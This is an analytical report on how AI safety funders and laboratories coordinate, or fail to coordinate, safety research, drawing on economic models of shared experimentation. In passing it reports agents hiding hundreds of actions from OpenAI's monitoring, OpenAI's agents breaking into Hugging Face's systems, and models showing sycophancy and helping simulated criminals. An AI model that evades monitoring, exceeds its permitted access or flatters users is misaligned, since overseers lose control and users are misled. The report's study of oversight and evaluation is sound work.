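
Copying also makes one funder's limits more harmful. If Coefficient declines a proposal because nobody had time to read it, or because it might embarrass Good Ventures, the refusal isn't evidence against the research. Other funders who don't know the reason may still lower their belief in it. In the example, a second funder with a favourable impression would stay at 50% and pay if it knew that the first had refused for an unrelated reason.

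### Who paid first for AI control?

AI control is research on safety measures that would still work if an AI system were trying to get around them. It was risky in the sense used here because nobody knew at the start whether such measures were possible. Redwood Research pioneered it, and Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, supported Redwood's early work.

Others followed, and by October 2025 researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, were also working on control. In 2026 a programme run by two American government agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, listed control as a subject on which it would fund university research. Mercor, a company that supplies AI training data, listed control as an interest of its new $5 million safety fund. Coefficient increased its support for Redwood to more than $70 million over two years.

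So the dominant funder acted as the pioneer, and others joined once there was work to look at. That is roughly what the theory predicts when one funder is much larger than the rest. It doesn't show that the followers had been waiting, because they may not have heard of the agenda earlier, and Mercor's fund didn't exist until September 2026.

The order was reversed when technical safety research expanded. AISTOF, which started in 2023 and has raised more than $30 million, was already making independent grants in areas that Coefficient was slow to enter. Coefficient then increased its giving to technical safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, and has said it was glad that AISTOF had been there first. Still, Coefficient was already a large funder of technical safety in 2024, when it gave about three times what Manifund estimates that AISTOF gave in 2025.

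Coefficient Giving says it made the change because its staff saw in early 2025 that better AI systems were making safety experiments easier, so progress now depended mainly on money and talent rather than on finding a useful approach. If that is accurate, Coefficient acted on evidence from AI development in general and not on the results of AISTOF's grants, although the change could look like a large funder free-riding on a small one.

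Both histories concern agendas that somebody funded. An agenda that never began because funders waited for each other would have no grantees to describe it and no first grant whose date could be recorded.

### What records would separate the explanations?

Free-riding and copying predict opposite reactions to another funder's decision, which makes them easier to tell apart. The table shows how a funder's willingness to pay for a test would change under each explanation.

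| Explanation | Another funder offers to pay | Another funder refuses | The funder hires more grantmakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | Falls | Rises | No change |
| Copying | Rises | Falls | Falls back on its own judgement more often |
| Too few grantmakers | Rises slightly, because somebody has checked the proposal | Little change | Rises |
| Too few founders | No change | No change | Rises only if the new staff recruit founders |
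| Shared scepticism | No change | No change | No change |

This test would require each funder's records of when it first considered an agenda, how likely it thought the agenda was to succeed, what it knew about other funders' plans, and why it said yes or no. It would also require knowing how much money the project could use, because a funder may withdraw after another's offer if the project no longer needs its grant.

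Sudden changes in one funder's plans would be the most informative, as new licences were in the North Sea. Two possible cases are the closure of the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026 and the arrival of the OpenAI Foundation. If other funders had been relying on the Long-Term Future Fund to try out unknown researchers, they should now start to support more of them. If funders free-ride on the OpenAI Foundation, they should cut back more on the subjects it has chosen, such as AI model safety, than on others. But a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading, because in 2026 nearly every funder is giving more for reasons of its own, and Coefficient has handed its career-transition programme to BlueDot.

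Refusals are the hardest data to obtain. Manifund comes closest to providing them, because its proposals are public whether or not anyone funds them, but its projects are small. Larger funders have good reasons not to publish their opinions of applicants they rejected. They could still give a researcher dated lists of refusals in confidence, with a short reason for each, and the researcher could match the lists to see which funder refused first.

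## Do AI laboratories rely on each other's safety research?

Much safety research takes place inside the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The strategic experimentation models assume that each player counts only its own returns. This is more realistic for laboratories than for foundations. A foundation may not mind who solves a problem, but a laboratory sells products, and a safer product can win customers or prevent an expensive accident. The models also assume that players affect each other only through what they learn, which is less realistic for laboratories because they compete for the same customers. Laboratories also choose what to publish, so a rival may never see the result of a test.

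### Three effects on a rival

Suppose laboratory A tests a new safety method and finds that it works. If A publishes the result, its rival B can use the method without paying for the test. This is the free information in the earlier models, and it reduces exploration because laboratories free-ride on each other's tests.

B may also benefit when A becomes safer, even if B learns nothing. An accident at A could lead governments to restrict both companies, and a bad enough accident would harm everyone. A also ignores this benefit to B when it decides whether to test.

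The third effect is on competitive position. If customers prefer the safer product, A gains some of B's customers, which encourages both laboratories to explore. But if testing mainly delays a release or reveals an embarrassing flaw, the laboratory that tests falls behind its competitor, and competition discourages exploration.

The earlier example of one test can include all three effects. The test costs 1, and a good method is worth 2.5 to each laboratory if both use it. Suppose 1.5 of this comes from the laboratory's own safer products and the other 1 comes from reduced risk, with 0.5 for each laboratory that uses the method. If A keeps the method secret, only A can use it, but A takes customers worth 2 from B.

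| | A publishes the method | A keeps it secret |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to A if the method works | 2.5 | 4 |
| Gain to B if the method works | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| A is willing to pay for the test above a belief of | 40% | 25% |
| The test is worthwhile for the two together above | 20% | 40% |

At a belief of 30%, A will run the test only if it can keep the method secret, although the two would gain more from a published result. At 50%, if results are public, each laboratory hopes the other will go first. If results are secret, each does better by testing whatever the other does, so they pay twice for the same answer. (These totals leave out the public, who may benefit from a test that loses the two companies money.)

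If A published after succeeding, it would lose customers worth 2 and gain only 0.5 from the reduced risk from B. It would publish voluntarily if the reduction in risk were worth more than the lost customers. So shared risk gives a laboratory less reason to run tests but more reason to publish the results.

### When firms learn from each other and race

*The Impact of Market Structure and Learning on the Tradeoff* (Besanko and Wu, 2013) adds competition to a model based on that of Keller and colleagues. According to Hörner and colleagues, it examines how learning and competition in the product market affect firms' incentives to cooperate in research and development.

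Besanko, Tong and Wu (2017), in *Subsidizing Research Programs with "If" and "When" Uncertainty*, use a closely related model. Several firms look for a breakthrough that may be impossible, and each can see what the others spend. The first firm to succeed wins a prize and ends the race. Each of the others gets a share σ of the prize's value, perhaps because it can imitate the breakthrough.

Take four laboratories with the numbers from the earlier joint project. A full budget costs 1 a year and, if the project is good, produces a success at a rate of 0.2 a year. The success is worth 50 to the winner. If σ is 100%, everyone gains equally and this is the joint project with visible spending. If σ is smaller, a laboratory also has a reason to come first. It spends its whole budget, whatever the others do, as long as

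0.2 × p × 50(1 − σ) is greater than 1.

The left side is the laboratory's expected gain from a year's spending, which comes from winning in place of one of the others, and the right side is the cost of that spending. If the others get half the prize, the condition holds at beliefs above 20%. The table shows how the outcome changes with σ.

| Share of the prize that each other laboratory gets | Total spending at a belief of 20% | Total spending at 15% | Joint cut-off | Chance of missing a good project, jointly |
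|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.12 | 0.04 | 2.5% | 6% |
| 50% | 4 | 0.14 | 4% | 10% |
| 20% | 4 | 4 | 6.3% | 16% |
| 0% | 4 | 4 | 10% | 26% |

*Total spending is for four laboratories that decide separately and behave alike, in full budgets. The chances assume a starting belief of 30%. All figures are calculated from the model's assumptions and don't appear in the paper.*

Laboratories that decide separately stop at 10% in every row and miss a good project 26% of the time. Cooperation would make exploration faster and longer if rivals share most of the prize, but it would change nothing if the winner takes everything.

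Besanko and colleagues don't let σ fall below zero, but a rival's success could leave a laboratory worse off. Suppose that when one laboratory succeeds, each of the others loses 5, a tenth of the prize. The four would stop at 14% if they decided jointly, but if they decided separately they would race at full speed at least until 10%, because each would ignore the losses its success caused the others. When rivalry outweighs the benefits that spill over to others, the laboratories explore more than would maximise their joint profit, so cooperation would reduce exploration.

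An older model of R&D without uncertainty supports the first half of this. Belleflamme (2013) explains that when spillovers are large, firms have little competitive reason to invest and are strongly tempted to free-ride, so cooperation raises investment. Hörner and colleagues add that if the overall effect on rivals is positive, firms that can respond to each other's past behaviour could explore at full speed without formal cooperation. They would still stop exploring at the same belief.

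Whether AI laboratories rely on each other's safety research therefore depends on the method. A better test for whether a model is secretly working against its developer is easy to copy once published, and few customers would pay extra for it, so it belongs near the top of the table. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also improves the product, so laboratories have a reason to develop it first and keep the details to themselves.

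### Waiting for fear of being beaten

A laboratory may hold back even though it would learn nothing useful by waiting. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) describes investors who compete to be first, but the result of each investment arrives only after a delay. An investor may therefore pay for a project and then find that someone else's earlier investment has already succeeded.

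Suppose results take two years, and rivals have spent three full budgets for a year each on projects whose results aren't yet known. If the agenda is good, there is a 55% chance that all of these projects will fail. A newcomer that puts the chance of a good agenda at 30% therefore sees only a 16% chance that the agenda is good and still unclaimed. If it needs an 18% chance to cover its costs, it stays out. If all the rivals' projects then fail and nobody has started another, the chance that the agenda is good falls to 19%, but no pending project can claim it first. A newcomer would now invest, although it is more pessimistic about the agenda than the one that stayed out.

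This pause looks like free-riding from outside, but an investor who fears being beaten hopes its rival will fail, whereas a free-rider hopes the rival will succeed. In the basic version of the model, total investment is the same as it would be under a single agency, and only the timing is inefficient. The explanation fits safety research only if being first brings a large reward, which is doubtful for a method that every laboratory may copy.

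In *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, Akcigit and Liu (2013) argue that competition also leads firms to hide their dead ends, because they benefit when competitors waste money on projects that have already failed elsewhere. Secrecy didn't reduce exploration in the earlier model with private results, but it could lead to too much of it, and here firms deliberately let competitors repeat failed work.

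### What laboratories publish and withhold

In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Anthropic acknowledges that a significant fraction of companies' internal alignment evaluation work is either unpublished or published only after long delays (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025). The paper says this limits what companies learn from each other and can leave them with blind spots. It doesn't attribute the unpublished or delayed work to competition, and another possible reason is that writing up internal work takes time.

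A laboratory might leave a test to a rival if it expected to read the results within a few months. Waiting is less attractive when the rival may never publish.

Bowman and colleagues mention that Anthropic was releasing its SHADE-Arena benchmark (a test of whether AI agents can carry out hidden sabotage), its materials for testing whether agents act against their users' interests, and an agent that examines other models automatically. Anthropic intended these for other developers as well as outside researchers. A release shows that a company is willing to share a method, but not that its rivals use it. The clearest evidence of adoption would be a laboratory adding a rival's published method to its routine tests, and none of the exchanges described here includes a documented case of that.

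The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, gives its members another way to share information. Its *Progress Update* describes a voluntary agreement, announced in March 2025, that lets signatories tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives examples such as possible attackers and models' ability to help develop weapons. These are mostly warnings, which a company can share without revealing how it solved a problem.

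In late 2026 the members went further and produced a common method for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes how the method scores a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how widely it applies, and how easy it is to find and use. Amazon and Google DeepMind say they contributed, and Anthropic credits security experts from across the member companies. A shared scale is useful only if several companies use it, so no company gains much by developing one alone. The framework is therefore better evidence that rivals can agree on standards than that they will pay for research that benefits others.

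### Testing each other's models

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own internal safety tests on each other's public models. Each relaxed some of its external safety filters for the tests. They exchanged results before publishing them on the same day in August.

Bowman and colleagues found that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's own models. They saw more worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which often cooperated with simulated users who asked for help with serious crimes. All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. Anthropic also learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results, and improved its tools by using them on unfamiliar models.

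This looks more like barter than free-riding, since each company received tests in exchange for its own. It also took little extra work, because both had already built the tests. OpenAI described the arrangement as a way to keep testing each laboratory's models against new and challenging scenarios, and Bowman and colleagues argued that no single team could explore every useful idea for an evaluation. If they are right, the two laboratories' tests complement each other, and each company still has a reason to do its own work.

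But the companies avoided the most sensitive material. They tested models that were already on sale, and Anthropic didn't use evaluations that needed access to the models' private reasoning. The exercise shows that rivals can exchange safety findings when doing so reveals little about their next products.

It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic have a lasting agreement to test each other's models. In September 2026 the news site The Information reported that they had negotiated a legally binding one. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, describes the talks as continuing. Each company would test the other's commercial models and agree not to keep the other's data. SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, a Korean report of the same story, places the talks earlier in the year and adds that a source didn't know whether the companies had concluded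 the deal. Both companies declined to comment.

The law may also discourage cooperation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has worried that joint safety work by leading companies could break competition law. SBS reports that paying subscribers filed an antitrust suit on 20 September, after he called for the industry to coordinate its pace and the heads of rival companies agreed. Laboratories may therefore avoid working with competitors because their lawyers advise against it.

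### A small joint fund

The laboratories have also jointly funded outside research. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* began in October 2023 with more than $10 million from the Forum's four founding companies and from philanthropists including Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. In December 2025 the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* listed 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals, that had received more than $5 million in total.

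Companies acting separately would probably underfund some of these projects. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed with the fund's support to help show whether models could assist dangerous work with viruses. Every developer can use such a test, but it is unlikely to attract customers to any of them.

The joint fund is small compared with what the companies plan to spend themselves. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, about a hundred times the fund's stated size. Free-riding could explain the fund's size, but companies might also prefer to do research in-house, where they can supervise it and give staff access to unreleased models. The fund still had money left after the grants announced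 in December 2025, so a lack of contributions can't be the only thing limiting its grants.

### A pledge and its match

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and for laboratories to let independent evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic committed to doing this. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings. Within a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called independent evaluators with "employee-like access" a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same.

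Competition explains Altman's response better than free-riding does, since a free-rider would have let Anthropic host the evaluators and then read what they published. Embedded evaluators take up staff time and may expose flaws, so accepting them is less of a disadvantage if a rival accepts them too. And a laboratory that refuses them after a rival has accepted them looks as if it has something to hide. But these reasons apply more strongly to matching Anthropic's public announcement than to matching the access it gives evaluators, which outsiders find hard to check.

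OpenAI's first programme offered less than Altman had suggested. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

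The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. The access is still substantial. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable.

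Anthropic's programme has drawn criticism too. Tom's Guide reports that its first embedded evaluator is Accenture, a consulting company that Anthropic will pay directly and that already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

The order of the pledges is also misleading about who moved first, because OpenAI had tried a form of embedded evaluation before it promised to match Anthropic's. METR and Redwood Research each placed a researcher inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, a month before Amodei's essay. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators found a way for AI agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. The public learned of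 this only in October.

It's hard to tell how much Anthropic's example mattered, because OpenAI may have had other reasons to invite assessors in. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then signed a voluntary White House accord that included independent assessment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as linking the November programme to that accord, and thezvi points out that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge.

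The July pilot also shows how competition limits the free information available to other laboratories. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive details. Another laboratory with a similar monitoring system would have learned more from the full report. AI companies also worry that evaluators could carry secrets to their rivals, and precautions against such leaks make it less useful for a laboratory to wait for the results of others' inspections.

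### Waiting, neglect or haste?

A laboratory may leave a safety agenda untested because it hopes to learn from a rival, because the agenda has no value for its products, or because competition leaves it no time. None of the cases above shows a laboratory postponing a test in the hope that a rival would run it. This is weak evidence that laboratories never do so, since such a decision would probably appear only in internal records. But laboratories leave so much work unpublished that they have less opportunity to free-ride than the standard model assumes.

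Neglect is also difficult to measure. The 2025 exercise included tests of whether models could undermine human oversight, which probably do little for current sales, so laboratories don't ignore such work completely. To find out whether they do too little of it, one would need to compare how much each laboratory spends on agendas that improve products with how much it spends on those that don't.

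There is more direct evidence of haste. Amodei asked the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed, adding that pacing had been a major topic inside OpenAI in recent weeks. Both run companies that could slow down alone, and saying that everyone must slow down together shifts some of the responsibility to their competitors. Even so, their statements are what one would expect if each feared losing ground by being the only one to take more time for safety work.

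Each problem would need a different remedy. If a laboratory is waiting for a rival's results, the two could agree on who will run which tests and publish the results. If it neglects a research agenda because customers won't pay for it, outside funders could support the work. If it is in a hurry to release, more money would do little, since it already has the budget but lacks the time. Such a laboratory might run more tests if its rivals agreed to delay their releases too.

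## What kinds of coordination would help, and at what cost?

Funders who act separately explore too little because each pays the full cost of its own tests but counts only its own part of the benefit. They could correct this by sharing the cost, dividing the work, changing who gains from a success, or pooling all their money in one fund.

### Sharing the cost of a test

The model of Keller and colleagues shows what share of the cost each funder should pay. Let b be the expected benefit to one funder from one more unit of exploration, whoever carries it out, and let c be the return that this unit gives up, which is s − gp. Suppose that a funder puts a share k of its budget into the risky agenda and that the others together spend K′ on it. The funder's expected return is

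s + K′b + k(b − c).

A funder controls only its own exploration, k, so it explores only when the benefit per unit of exploration, b, is greater than the cost, c. It gets the benefit of the others' exploration, K′b, whether or not it explores.

Now suppose that all N funders split the cost of every unit of exploration equally. Each pays c/N for a unit, whether or not it made the grant, and its expected return becomes

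s + (K′ + k)(b − c/N).

It now explores whenever b is greater than c/N, which is exactly the condition that the group would use if it decided jointly.

In the running example, at a belief of 5%, another year of exploring with one full budget would give up 0.85 in returns and bring each of the four funders an expected benefit of 0.40. No funder would give up 0.85 alone for that benefit, but each would give up a quarter of it, or 0.21. If they split the loss equally, they would therefore continue to the efficient cut-off of 2.9%. They would also explore at full speed, because a funder that left the next grant to another would still pay a quarter of it and so save nothing by waiting.

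When four equal funders share costs equally, each dollar from the funder making the grant is matched by three dollars in total from the other three.

The effect of a match depends on who pays for it. If an outside donor covers three quarters of the cost, each funder's own exploration becomes cheap, but it still benefits from the other funders' exploration for free. The funders stop at the same efficient cut-off but explore more slowly before they reach it.

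| Belief | No match | Outside donor pays three quarters | The four share every cost equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.39 | 3.57 | 4 |
| 15% | 0.10 | 1.65 | 4 |
| 10% | 0.002 | 0.62 | 4 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.08 | 4 |

*Total spending on the risky agenda by four funders who behave alike, in full budgets, while no breakthrough has come. Calculated from Keller and colleagues' equations.*

A smaller match still helps. Without a match, the funders stop exploring at 9.1% and abandon a good agenda 23% of the time. A one-for-one match lowers these figures to 5.3% and 13%, and a two-for-one match lowers them to 3.7% and 9%.

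The cost in these formulas is net of the immediate return from a breakthrough. If the other funders paid three quarters of every grant and the pioneer kept that whole return, the pioneer would explore slightly too long, until its belief fell to about 2.3% or lower. Research funders can probably ignore this error, since they can't estimate their beliefs to within half a percentage point.

### What can go wrong with a match

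An equal split can fail if the funders benefit unequally. In the example of one test costing 1, suppose that a good agenda is worth 4 to one funder and 1 to the other. If both think there is a 24% chance that the agenda is good, their expected benefits are 0.96 and 0.24. The total of 1.2 exceeds the cost, so together they should run the test. But the second funder would lose 0.26 by paying half, so it would refuse. Both would gain if they paid in proportion to their benefits, 80% and 20%, but each would then have a reason to understate how much it values the agenda.

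Funders may also relabel ordinary grants as exploratory. Under a three-for-one match, a funder pays only a quarter of a grant's cost, so it would gain from any grant worth more to it than that, even if nobody learned anything. The group therefore needs a rule about what counts as exploration, such as matching only the first grants to an agenda, up to a fixed total. This rule is easy to check, but it would exclude a large second test of an agenda whose first results were ambiguous, which may be the test other funders most need.

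A match also pays for exploration that would have happened anyway. In the running example, the funders would carry out 7.3 funder-years unaided. An outside donor that matched three-for-one from the start would pay for about 10 of the efficient 13.4 funder-years but add only 6.1. It could save money by offering the match only once the funders' belief had fallen to 9.1%, but the funders would then have a reason to overstate their pessimism. This matters less within a group of equal funders, because the payments between them cancel out if they all make similar exploratory grants.

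### Dividing the work

Funders can avoid these payments if each tests a different agenda. Suppose there are two risky agendas. Each costs 1 to test and has a 30% chance of being good, in which case it brings each funder 2.5. A funder that tested one without help would lose 0.25 on average. If each funder tests one and they share the results, each spends 1 and expects 1.5 in benefits, for an average net gain of 0.5.

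Either funder could do better still by skipping its own test and reading the other's report, gaining 0.75 instead of 0.5. If they expect to make a similar exchange every year, a funder that cheats gains an extra 0.25 once and then loses 0.5 in every later year, so cheating is worthwhile only if it cares very little about the future. As long as new agendas keep arriving, the funders can always respond to cheating by withholding the next exchange. With a single agenda and conclusive breakthroughs, no threat can keep them exploring below the lone funder's cut-off, because at the end they have nothing left to withhold from each other.

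The weakness of this arrangement is that only one funder judges each agenda. If that funder tests it badly or quietly loses interest, the others may think somebody is still looking after it.

Funders could also take turns on the same agenda. Keller and colleagues show that if two funders swap the roles of pioneer and free-rider often enough, both do better than when they behave alike, except at beliefs just above the lone funder's cut-off. They compare their most elaborate version, in which the turns become ever shorter, to models of public goods where people give in smaller and smaller amounts and stop if anybody fails to give. A foundation could similarly pay for three months of work and let another foundation pay for the next three, so neither would lose much if the other stopped paying. But every handover takes up another grantmaker's time, and few good researchers would leave a secure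 job for one that depended on a different board's approval every quarter.

### Pledges that bind only if others join

A funder can remove the risk of paying alone by promising to pay only if others do. In the two-funder example at a belief of 30%, each could sign a pledge to pay half the cost if the other signed. Neither can lose by signing, because the pledge costs nothing if the other funder refuses, and each gains 0.25 if both sign.

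With more funders, the group has to decide how many must sign for the test to go ahead. Suppose that, at a belief of 10%, ten funders each expect to gain 0.25 from a test that costs 1. If the pledge requires all ten to sign, each pays 0.10 and expects a net gain of 0.15, and nobody can free-ride, because one refusal cancels the test. But a funder could easily fail to sign for an innocent reason. If each independently has a 90% chance of being able to sign in time, all ten will do so only 35% of the time.

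If five signatures are enough, the pledge will hold even if a few funders don't sign. But a funder that signs loses up to 0.20, while one that stays out gets the same information without that loss. Each would rather let the others sign, so all of them may wait. A pledge is therefore either fragile or open to free-riding, although a group of three or four funders can probably manage the fragile kind.

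The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) offers Matching Pledges, which its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* defines as commitments by funders in one of its rounds to match outside donations at some rate, such as 2-to-1, up to a fixed amount. According to SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, applicants propose the rate and specify how much they want as a standard grant, how much outside money they want SFF to match, and a deadline for raising it. They can also exclude particular donors from the match, which could prevent gifts already promised from triggering it.

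In the running example, a two-for-one match would lower the cut-off from 9.1% to 3.7%. But SFF's pledge goes to a recipient, who must then find outside donors, and this is much easier for an established organisation with a mailing list than for two researchers with an untried idea. The standard grant that comes with the pledge may therefore help a first test more than the match.

### Paying the funder that succeeds

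Another approach is to leave the costs alone and change who gets the reward. Wu (2024), in *Sharing Credit for Joint Research*, starts from Keller and colleagues' model and lets the players agree in advance how to divide the gains from a breakthrough. Wu points out that a player already weighs correctly what it would gain by making the breakthrough itself. What it ignores is the effect of its breakthrough on everybody else. The agreement is therefore efficient when that effect is zero, which means that

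a loser's yearly return afterwards + r × any one-off payment to it = s,

where a loser is any player that didn't make the breakthrough. The losers should end up exactly as well off as if they had the safe option forever. If they get more than this, players free-ride. If they get less, players explore for too long because they are afraid of losing. An equal split gives the losers too much and a winner-takes-all prize gives them too little.

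The condition doesn't depend on how many players there are or how quickly a good agenda produces breakthroughs. The contract also works when players can't see each other's effort, and the efficient outcome is then the only equilibrium. If players have different budgets, the guarantee to each loser should be proportional to its budget. But if some players produce more from each unit of effort than others, the contract fails, because a single bonus can't give all of them the right incentive.

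In the running example, a breakthrough raises the earnings of each of the other three funders from 1 a year to 3, a gain worth 40 today. Wu's contract would require each of them to pay all 40 to the funder that made the breakthrough, twice the 20 that a full budget spent on the safe agenda forever is worth. No foundation's board would sign such a contract, and a foundation whose return is a lower risk of disaster couldn't pay, because it can't transfer that return. The contract suits companies better, since they earn profits they can transfer.

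Wu has another version for collaborators who can't or don't want to name a winner. They divide part of the reward according to each one's share of the total effort at the moment of the breakthrough, and the rest equally. In equilibrium they all work fully until the end and receive the same amount, but anyone who slackened would receive less. Funders could divide public credit this way, with part of each one's credit depending on how much it was paying when the result came. This would discourage them from dropping out early. The weakness is that breakthroughs in the model come without warning, whereas people in a small field often hear that a project is going well. A funder could then join just before the announcement and share the credit, while one that had paid for the difficult early years and left would get no credit for them.

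### Publishing on one date

If funders agree to keep their results private until a fixed date, none of them can save money by waiting for another's report before then. In the running example, however, the simplest version of this works only if they start with a belief of about 56%. Each funder would then spend its whole budget on exploring for about 4.7 years, and together the four would do the efficient 18.9 funder-years. A funder with no success of its own by then would have a belief of one third, at which the risky agenda's expected return still equals the safe one's. Funders who started at 30% would not have this reason to continue, because the risky agenda's expected return would already be lower than the safe one's.

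In the model, the silence does no harm, because all the funders are already putting everything into the agenda and a rival's breakthrough wouldn't change what they do. In practice, teams often use each other's results to decide what to try next, and withholding a result for nearly five years could waste much of their work. Oil companies' well data leaked long before the end of their confidential period, and researchers who meet at conferences would probably keep secrets no better. A shorter silence, in which each funder finishes a pilot before seeing the results of anyone else's, would do less harm and lead to fewer leaks.

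### How the S-process turns opinions into grants

Some AI safety funders already make decisions together. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses a method called the S-process, in which "recommenders" evaluate applications on behalf of funders. According to its *SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement*, each recommender writes a marginal value function for every application, meaning how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. Each funder writes similar functions for the recommenders to show how much it wants to delegate to each. A program simulates the results of different delegations, and everyone can discuss them and revise their numbers before the funders settle the final grants.

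Suppose, for illustration, that a recommender values the first dollar to project X at 10 and the first dollar to project Y at 6. The value of each further dollar falls steadily, reaching zero at $200,000 for X and $600,000 for Y. The best way to divide $320,000 is $120,000 for X and $200,000 for Y, because the next dollar is then worth 4 in either project. If the recommender learns that somebody else has given X $120,000, the next dollar to X is worth less than the first dollar to Y, so the money moves to Y. The method therefore prevents two people from filling the same gap by accident.

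In the second half of 2021, six recommenders advised three funders through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund reported that this process favoured projects that at least one recommender was excited about over projects that all of them agreed on. A recommender who thinks a project is worthless can decline to support it but can't veto it. This helps untested agendas, since experts are likely to disagree about them.

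Lightcone Commons uses the same process with a wider group of funders. According to *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, written by an evaluator from the first round, anyone giving away at least $100,000 this year can join, and funders can bring their own evaluators. Under the rules in the organisers' announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, each funder pays for what it values most, and funders who choose the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away overall.

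This is close to the efficient cost-sharing rule in the theory. If funders benefit in proportion to their budgets, a proportional split makes each weigh its share of the benefit against the same share of the cost, so their joint decision is efficient. But a funder can still gain by misstating its preferences. In the earlier example with two grants and three agendas, where each funder values the other's favourite at only 3, a funder that pretended to prefer its own favourite could get 18 instead of the 15.5 from sharing the cost. Misstating preferences is harder when evaluators discuss their valuations openly, because a funder would have to explain why it ranked an excellent project so low.

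Lightcone Commons adds a 5% fee, with 2% going to the evaluators who direct the money and 3% to the platform. Funders who distribute large amounts pay lower rates. Paying evaluators makes sense in a field that is short of grantmakers. But at 2%, an evaluator earns $600 on a $30,000 test and $60,000 on a $3 million grant, and the larger grant probably doesn't take a hundred times as long to check. An evaluator who wanted to earn more would spend little time on small tests of new ideas.

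SFF's small, fast speculation grants partly address this. An application normally needs one before SFF considers it in a main round, though recommenders can grant exemptions. A speculation grant can therefore pay for a first test, and the main round can pay for what comes after. The requirement also means that applicants normally have to interest a Speculator to enter the round. *Lightcone Commons* explains that its organiser intends to drop this requirement, so researchers whom no Speculator has noticed could still reach the evaluators.

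### First tests or proven work?

A project can have many funders who didn't share the risk of its first test. FAR.AI, a research organisation founded in 2022, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had received commitments of more than $30 million during 2025. Its main supporters were Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund, which the laboratories helped to finance. FAR.AI planned to expand its research team from 15 people to more than 30.

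By then FAR.AI had published research on how people can make AI systems fail and had run events for thousands of researchers. The money was therefore mostly for expanding an organisation that funders could already judge, though some of it will pay for new work, such as a technical governance team. The announcement doesn't reveal whether the five supporters decided together or one after another. FAR.AI calls their support a strong vote of confidence in its research agenda, but if some of them gave because others had, it is weaker evidence than five separate judgements would be.

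The Alignment Project comes closer to sharing the cost of first tests. The UK AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and foundations. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that new partners raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, an average of about £450,000 each.

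Several of these projects apply ideas from other fields that haven't yet proved useful for AI safety. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are leading one on how rules and incentives could help control AI systems, including what those systems should remember or forget. Surya Ganguli and the physicist Eva Silverstein are testing whether a new training method makes it easier to predict what a model will learn. If this method fails at a realistic scale, every funder can learn from the failure.

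However, the UK AI Security Institute's rules for applicants favour new ideas from established people. Its *How to apply* asks for novel approaches that go beyond incremental improvements, and also for a team with the track record to carry them out. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after the researchers have reported on their milestones. A university can cover salaries until the money arrives, but a new independent team may not be able to. Newcomers to the field do get some help if they are shortlisted, since shortlisted applicants spend four weeks improving their proposals with an assigned expert.

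Each member of the coalition may score applications by its own criteria and set its own terms, so the coalition isn't quite a common fund. But the members clearly share the work of finding and checking applicants, which may be worth more than sharing the grants if grantmakers' time is scarce.

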